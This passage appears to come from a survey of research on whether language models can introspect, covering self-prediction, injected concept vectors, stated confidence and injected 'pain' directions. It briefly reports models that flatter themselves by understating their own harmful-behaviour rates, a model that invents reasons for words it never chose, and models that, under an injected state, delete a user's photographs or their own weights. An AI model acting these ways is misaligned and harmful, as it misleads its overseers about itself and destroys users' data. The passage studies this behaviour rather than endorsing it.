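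Lindsey takes the fixed-vector result as a sign that these reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The result shows that the reports depend on the model's internal state, but a general bias towards a concept would produce the same dependence.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated. Each vector had little effect on answers about the other tendency, only 10 to 22 per cent of which counted as self-aware. They found no sign of a shared component for self-knowledge.

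However, a push towards one concept can't explain the preferences of Macbeth and Thor. The 100 characters had 500 random preference weights in total, and no existing concept combines a love of quiet flats with a dislike of high ceilings, so the models must have learned something more detailed.

### Predicting one's own answers

An older experiment tested more directly for privileged access by comparing a model with a well-informed outsider. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they would give, such as what the second character of their output would be if they had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u" without writing "Fuji" first.

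Untrained models did about as well as a rule that always gave the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Both had to predict the first model's answers on new kinds of task:

| What they predicted | The model itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
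| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama's answer would change under influence, as when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own short answers better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one being more capable in general. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35 per cent. But Llama had no advantage in predicting when it would give in to pressure. For properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

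In another test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had relied on a stored list of facts about its earlier answers, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

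### Near-twins as a control

GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama because the two differ in training data and design. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models of varying similarity, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion weights and gave none of them extra training.

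For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities it gives to the sentences, and the other compares the probabilities of its replies when asked which sentence is better:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2),\qquad \Delta_{\text{asked}}=\log P(\text{“1”})-\log P(\text{“2”})$$

Suppose a model assigns "The cats are asleep" 20 times the probability of "The cats is asleep". The direct preference is the natural log of 20, or 3.0. If the model answers "1" with a probability of 0.9 and "2" with 0.1, the stated preference is the natural log of 0.9/0.1, or 2.2. The researchers also swapped the order of the sentences and averaged the results.

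If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a very similar model, but they did not. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences on grammar never exceeded 0.25. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but once the researchers adjusted for similarity, a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. The researchers found the same when models chose the next word, including in nonsense sentences with no right answer.

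A near-twin is a demanding control, perhaps too demanding to use alone. On grammar, the OLMo twins' direct preferences were so alike that almost anything true of one model was also true of the other. The comparisons with less similar models make the negative result more convincing.

In both studies, models without special training show little ability to report on themselves. Neither study settles whether a twin of Llama, trained on Llama's answers, could predict those answers as well as Llama can. Song and colleagues also suggest that Betley's models may have relied on pretraining text that describes insecure code as dangerous.

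*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the group, proposes a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, predicting a second character may not count, because an outsider with access to Llama can run it on the sentence and see the result. In the paper's own test, models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models. This is unsurprising, since the setting takes effect after the forward pass and a model can infer it only from the text.

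### Habits across many situations

Users are more likely to ask a chatbot how it generally behaves than what its second character would be. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on six smaller models and three frontier ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used nine behavioural tests. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The models had to predict such rates, and the scores below are average correlations with what they actually did:

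| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the test questions and asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the test questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the test questions | 0.35 |
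| The other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models made more accurate predictions when they saw the test questions, but not when they were asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. Asking about themselves did make their answers more flattering. When they had only a description of the tests for harmful behaviour, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. Frontier models did not predict themselves detectably better than smaller ones, though the margin of error allows for a small improvement.

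Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of rate they had been trained on, but the training changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they behaved before it.

### Observation, simulation or storage

A correct self-report could come about in at least three ways, and they lead to different predictions.

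| Explanation | How the model arrives at its report | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | It reads the activations that are driving a choice | Changing those activations changes the report at once; without a choice under way, there is nothing to report |
| Simulation | It computes the answer it would give, then describes it | Reports follow any change in behaviour, but fail for answers too long to compute in one forward pass |
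| Stored self-knowledge | Training on choices also changed the weights that produce self-descriptions | Reports work without a choice under way, and can go out of date if later training changes only the behaviour |

Simulation, the explanation Binder and colleagues propose, best fits the self-prediction results. It explains why the models could predict the second character of their output but not a story they would write, and why their predictions changed when their behaviour did. It also fits the poor results on general habits, because no single forward pass contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across a whole subject.

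Simulation is a less natural explanation for the preference weights. A model that simulates Macbeth's choice between two flats gets only a letter, such as B, and countless combinations of five preference weights lead to B. Stored self-knowledge seems more likely. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on choices may have instilled a disposition to report the preferences without looking inward, and Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility. But the prompts always showed two options, so the models could also have been reading a preference as they applied it. A simple first test would be to ask for Macbeth's preference weights without showing any flats.

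*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also trained models only on decisions, and some of them then reported their preferences faithfully. The researchers disabled layers and estimated the effect of changing particular activations. They found that these models represented their preferences in the same places that their reports seemed to depend on, which suggests a common cause for the choice and the report. This doesn't distinguish observation from storage, because the choice and the report could both draw on the same stored preference. The method also works only for comparing groups of models, in a simple setting and with one model family.

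A model trained on accurate reports might learn to produce the right report without using the state that the report is supposed to describe. A higher correlation after such training is therefore not enough to show that the model has become better at examining itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) is about preventing this problem.

### Stated confidence

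When a chatbot says it is 90 per cent sure of an answer, it is also reporting on itself, and the report is easy to check against the facts. Researchers distinguish calibration from sensitivity. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct about 90 per cent of the time. It has good sensitivity if its confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

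Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it states 60 per cent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which answers to trust. If it instead states 95 per cent for every correct answer and 85 per cent for every wrong one, its sensitivity is perfect, but it is far too confident overall.

Researchers still disagree about whether models' stated confidence tracks correctness, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues. Some of the studies it reviews find behaviour that resembles human self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are far from giving effective confidence judgements. The survey also cites evidence that models make things up with high certainty across many tasks.

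Reporting confidence in an answer differs from reporting a preference weight. A confidence report predicts whether the answer is correct, and it can be accurate even if the model has no information about how it produced the answer. For example, an outsider could assign high confidence to an answer about the capital of France and low confidence to one about a minor medieval bishop, because the second question is harder. A model could also convert the probability it assigns to its answer into a stated percentage, which would be a form of self-prediction.

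Comparison with a second model can help here too. If a model judges its own chances of being right more accurately than a second model trained on its record of right and wrong answers, the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain that accuracy. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tried this comparison in 2022 on models at the level of GPT-3. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

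## Reporting a concept injected into the activations

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence by grading its answers, but they usually can't check its reports about its own activations because they don't know what a correct report would contain. Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known concept into the activations, a method he calls concept injection. He added a vector for a word such as "bread" to the residual stream of a running Claude model and asked whether it noticed anything. This doesn't change the weights or the prompt. Once the software stops adding the vector and discards the affected KV cache, the only remaining effect of the injection is the text the model wrote.

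### One trial with the word "bread"

Lindsey made the vector in the same way as for aquariums. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread.", recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}}=h(\text{bread})-\frac1N\sum_{w}h(w),\qquad h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha\,v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $h(w)$ is the recorded vector for the word $w$, and the second formula gives the injection. If one number in the residual stream is 0.9 for bread and 0.2 on average for the other words, an injection at strength $\alpha=2$ raises that number by 1.4 at every affected token $t$.

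In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that he or she can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The software adds the vector to the activations at the layer it came from, starting at the line break before "Trial 1" and continuing until the end of the reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could base its report on the odd word in its own text. The yes-or-no question matters too, because injecting "bread" doesn't in itself make "yes" more likely.

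### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, still far below 20. He also varied the vector and the question:

| Test on Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
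|---|---|
| Concept vector, unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no | No increase in "yes" |
| Random vector, as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Prompt that lets the model pick any topic if it detects nothing | Success in 18% of 50 trials |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of injection | "Yes" rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept |

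Letting the model choose its topic freely tests whether it says yes only as a way to start talking about bread. It could now talk about bread even after saying no, and the success rate hardly changed. The last row shows how much the result depends on the explanation in the prompt.

The model failed in several ways. At low strengths, it usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied an injection but wrote about the concept anyway, adding in one case that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. When injected with "vegetables", the model replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. With injections in late layers, it sometimes wrote the word first and then remarked on it. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

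Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, but among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better. Models that had only been pretrained often reported injections that had not happened, and none of them did better on balance than a model that ignored the injection.

### Injected words and written words

Since the vector comes from activations on text, an injection might make the model behave as if the word had been in its prompt. To test this, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected the vector for an unrelated word at the sentence's tokens. He then asked the model either which word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. Every model did both far more often than chance, which was 10 per cent for picking the injected word from a list of ten. Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best, though they did much worse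 without the instruction to answer immediately. The injected word could therefore affect the first answer without overwriting the text the model needed for the second.

Another experiment, closer to ordinary use, relied on prefilling, a feature of some software that lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled an irrelevant answer such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he had injected the vector for "bread" at the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 apologised less often and tended to claim the word as its own, inventing a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, did not have this effect.

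The model's judgement of whether the answer was its own must therefore depend on activations from before the answer. These activations, which Lindsey describes as prior intentions, needn't contain a plan to say "bread". The injection changed the keys and values stored for the sentence, which may simply make "bread" look like a more natural response to it. The best layer for this effect was just over halfway through the model, earlier than the best layer for reporting an injection, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

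### Evidence that switches off a default "no"

Only Anthropic can inject vectors into Claude, so most later work uses open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. For 242 of the concepts, the model answered "yes" in at least 32 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms under the original prompt.

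To trace how it did this, they split the computation into features, as in the work on 36 + 59. Soon after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to the disturbance, more strongly when it is larger. Different concepts activate different carriers, but all of these suppress the same set of gate features in later layers, which normally promote the answer "no". A similar arrangement stops Claude 3.5 Haiku from replying that it doesn't know a familiar person.

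Pretrained Gemma lacks this circuit. It reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent without. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The version after supervised fine-tuning still gave many false alarms, but after direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, these almost disappeared. They then gave the supervised version short further training of different kinds:

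| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Preference pairs | +14.4 points |
| The better answers only | −13.5 points |
| Preference pairs in shuffled order of preference | +0.6 points |
| Preference pairs with the preference reversed | −21.8 points |

A negative figure means the model reported injections more often when there were none. The benefit seems to come from comparing better and worse answers, since the better answers alone did not help. The topic of the pairs mattered little. Nobody designed this training to teach models about their activations, and why it helps is still unclear. It may be enough that the training makes the model reliably answer "no" by default, which evidence of a disturbance can then override.

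Post-training also seems to reduce detection. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training a single vector to add to the activations raised detection by 75 points on concepts not in its training data, without more false alarms. Singh and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B for the task and reached 95.5 per cent detection with no false alarms. High rates after such training show what a model can learn to report, which may be more than it could report before.

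### Finding the altered token

When a model answers in free-form text, another model has to judge whether the answer is right. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiple-choice task instead. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them, or at none, and the model must output the label of the altered token or "none". They score only the first output token, so the model can't use anything it has already written as a clue.

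| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correctly answered "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The results are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and they varied greatly with the labels. With digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 trials in which nothing had changed. The models also had an easier test than Claude, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials.

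The model's report depends in large part on two small groups of attention heads. Gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a position, and router heads, one or two in a later layer, affect which position it reports. The router heads attend mostly to the token just after the altered one, and when the researchers redirected that attention to another candidate, the model tended to report that candidate instead.

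To separate the two roles, they took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of these trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads' outputs carried the location.

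The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. For the better-located concepts, the main change in the keys was only 8 to 22 per cent larger, but the gate heads' queries responded to it 20 to 80 per cent more strongly. A model can therefore fail to report a large injection if these heads respond to it only weakly.

### A bias towards "yes"

An injected vector could make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that such a general shift toward "yes" can explain apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B, according to Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). Opus 4.1's answers to Lindsey's unrelated questions are evidence against this explanation for that model. But a model may be much surer that people can't breathe under water than that nobody has altered its activations, and a less certain "no" should be easier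 to change to "yes".

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B in *Latent Introspection* (2026). On questions with clear answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability changed by up to 25.8 points. On the question about injection, it changed by up to 39.1 points, but in several versions of the test it changed more on the questions the model often gets wrong. Greater uncertainty may therefore explain part of the effect in this model.

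Other results are harder to explain this way. In Zou and colleagues' task, a general bias could make a model name some position instead of "none", but it couldn't tell the model which one. Macar and colleagues tested whether a single direction in the activations triggers "yes". If it did, the model would detect a vector $v$ only when its product with that direction, $d\cdot v$, exceeded some positive threshold. For two concepts $A$ and $B$,

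$$d\cdot(v_A-v_B)=-\,d\cdot(v_B-v_A)$$

so at most one of the two differences could trigger detection. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both did so in 23.3 per cent of cases. One direction does explain a good deal, though. When the researchers exchanged only the part of each vector that lay along it, detection of the well-detected concepts fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

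Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something is wrong but can't reliably tell what. Singh and colleagues report that Lederman and Mahowald found that models often fall back on common words when they guess the injected concept. Some of Lindsey's results fit this. When he injected random vectors, Opus 4.1 named words such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror" with no discernible pattern.

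Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different mechanisms, and that naming happens in later layers. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, the detection rate rose by 53 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly rose by only 19.5 points, from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. Most of the extra detections therefore came with a wrong name or none.

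Naming the injected concept is less surprising than recognising that it doesn't belong. If software adds a vector for bread, we would expect the later layers to make "bread" more likely, just as they turn any other content of the residual stream into words. Recognising that the vector doesn't belong requires some comparison with the rest of the context. Lindsey's 20 per cent is a strict measure because it counts only trials in which the model did both, but it doesn't show that a single process was responsible.

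### When a prompt causes the disturbance

In Lindsey's experiment, an injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model that detected any oddity would score as well as one that detected changes to its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition they call gaslighting. They left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

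Singh and colleagues reproduced Lindsey's result in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which detected a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But when the models could report only an injected thought or nothing, they also often classified the misleading prompt as an injection. Singh and colleagues then offered three choices: a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations or neither. Llama performed at about chance level and chose manipulated activations too often. Qwen mostly answered "neither".

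The two-way result is weaker than it looks, because the model had no correct option for a manipulated prompt and could plausibly have counted an imposed obsession as an injected thought. The three-way test included a correct option, which the model could have identified by reading the prompt, so its failure suggests that its reports don't distinguish where a disturbance came from. The failure may also mean that these models were poor at the task as worded. Results varied with the wording, and Qwen's preference for "neither" isn't what one would expect from a good detector of general oddity.

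Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They take the division between gate and router heads as evidence that the model doesn't just translate the change directly into words. They also replaced the candidate tokens in the text with concept words, without an injection, and the models rarely identified the positions of those words. So an odd word in a list does not have the same effect as an injected vector. But such a word is a much weaker disturbance than a prompt about an obsession, so this result doesn't directly answer Singh and colleagues' experiment.

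Much of the remaining dispute is about what should count as introspection. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. Its report would be accurate and grounded, yet few people would say that the program examines itself. The models are more selective than that, since Zou and colleagues' models were worse than chance at locating the change when the vectors were random but of the same length. But a more selective detector could still work without representing anything as its own state. Singh and colleagues would want the signal to respond to many kinds of abnormal processing and to affect other behaviour, for example by making the model more cautious. The existing experiments mostly test one kind of disturbance and one kind of report.

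### An injection that only the cache carries

Lindsey kept adding the vector while Claude answered, so it could have affected the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed an opening message and a short fixed reply, then switched the injection off before adding the question. The earlier text was the same with and without the injection, and only the keys and values stored for it differed, so any effect on the answer had to come through the KV cache.

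Processing the conversation again, which normally rebuilds a deleted cache, would here have erased every trace of the concept.

The researchers measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is", averaged over nine concepts. With a plain explanation of the experiment, injecting a concept raised it only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When they added a document arguing that the cache makes introspection possible, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The document was there with and without the injection, so it can't explain the difference on its own, but it did make the answer depend on the injection.

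They also applied the logit lens to the layers in between. In the prompts they examined, a clear difference appeared around layer 48 of 64, well above the injected layers. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent near layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A test based only on the model's replies would miss most of this. The cause of the late drop is unknown. Macar and colleagues' gate features might explain it, but nobody has tested whether Qwen has them.

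The same cached activations contained information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order, and used the logit lens to read its choice of number. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 9=3.17$ bits, and the readout supplied at most 1.66. It identified "programming" almost every time and "death" in 89 per cent of trials, but never "cats" or "bread". Under the prompt that yielded 1.66 bits, detection was no better than chance. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a readout shows only that the injection still has effects, not that the model recognises it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

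Small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects. A vague question, asking whether some concept seemed particularly salient, gave 68 to 84 per cent accuracy, where 50 is chance. The highest score came with meaningless filler text in place of the document. A prompt that wrongly described the injection as fine-tuning worked about as well as the correct description, so the model apparently couldn't tell what had happened to it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. A low detection rate under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect injections. The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection, because an injected concept is more salient.

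### Injected pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. When they added it to fine-tuned models, the models more often pressed buttons described as deleting a user's photographs or their own weights. Ferrara asked whether Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 can report this state. He also tested the Qwen models with adapters that the earlier researchers had trained to stop the models from denying feelings.

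Ferrara added the pain direction to the model's activations while it carried out a neutral task. In a new turn, he asked the model whether anything had changed and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. An injection also changes what a model writes, so the model could infer its state from its own text. Ferrara therefore repeated each question with the same altered text but no injection, and counted only the reports beyond those made in this control.

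The models almost never produced such reports. For the 7B and 8B models, he compared 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength. In 106 of them, the injected state never produced a correct report where the text alone had failed, and in the other two it did so once each. Qwen2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction on during the question gave much the same result at about the strength used in the original study, so the lack of reports was not due to switching it off beforehand.

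| Measure | With pain injected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Names pain while the direction stays on, original strength | At most 1.9% | – |
| Classifier tells pain from sadness in the activations | 98–100% | 58–77% from the altered text alone |
| Names the state after training to report it (three models without adapters) | 100% | 0% before training |
| Qwen2.5 32B deletes the user's photographs rather than turn on a lamp | 80–83% | 16–29% with sadness injected |

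At higher strengths the reports became hard to interpret. Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of its replies about itself, but it also found pain in a neutral passage by somebody else 38.3 per cent of the time, because the vector had affected the model's writing in general. Some other injected states appeared more often in self-reports than in judgements of the passage. At one strength, Qwen2.5 7B named injected fear in 37.2 per cent of its self-reports and 7.5 per cent of its judgements.

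The behaviour is less specific to pain than the lamp result suggests. When the alternative was a button that did nothing, injected sadness often led to as many harmful choices as injected pain. Button order also mattered. In one of these comparisons, Qwen2.5 32B deleted the user's files in 67.3 per cent of trials when the delete button came first and 9.4 per cent when it came second. Part of the vector's effect may be to make the model favour whichever option it reads first.

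"Pain" may also not be the right name for the state. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid", and none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model that chose "sadness" might have been describing its altered activations reasonably well. But mislabelling can't explain the main result, because the models mostly answered that nothing had changed.

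Ferrara's results show that a state can affect what a model does and be easy to read from its activations, yet hardly appear in the model's answers about itself. They don't contradict Lindsey's results, because Ferrara's models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1 and the test requires a report that the model couldn't have drawn from the altered text.

### Claims about feelings

When Claude correctly detects and names an injected concept, it often adds other details. Opus 4.1 compared one injection to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", and after others it described emotional reactions. Lindsey could verify only that an injection had taken place and which concept it was, and he warns that Claude may have made up the rest. Claude's explanations for prefilled words are a reason for caution, because it made up a history for a word that Lindsey had chosen. His experiments were not meant to settle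 whether Claude has subjective experience.

Training also changes what models report about their internal states. With one wording of the prompt, Ferrara found that the adapter trained against denying feelings made Qwen2.5 7B report a pattern with no emotional character in 90 to 96 per cent of trials, including those with no injection. The unmodified model never gave that answer. Neither model's usual reply is evidence about whether it feels anything.

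The models that Ferrara trained to report their states made no mistakes on the states they had learned, but this accuracy doesn't show whether they felt anything. Accuracy here means agreement with the name a researcher gave to a vector, and it would be the same either way. It also hardly extended to new states. After Ferrara trained Qwen2.5 7B on a set of states that included pain but not sadness, the model reported injected sadness as pain in every trial.
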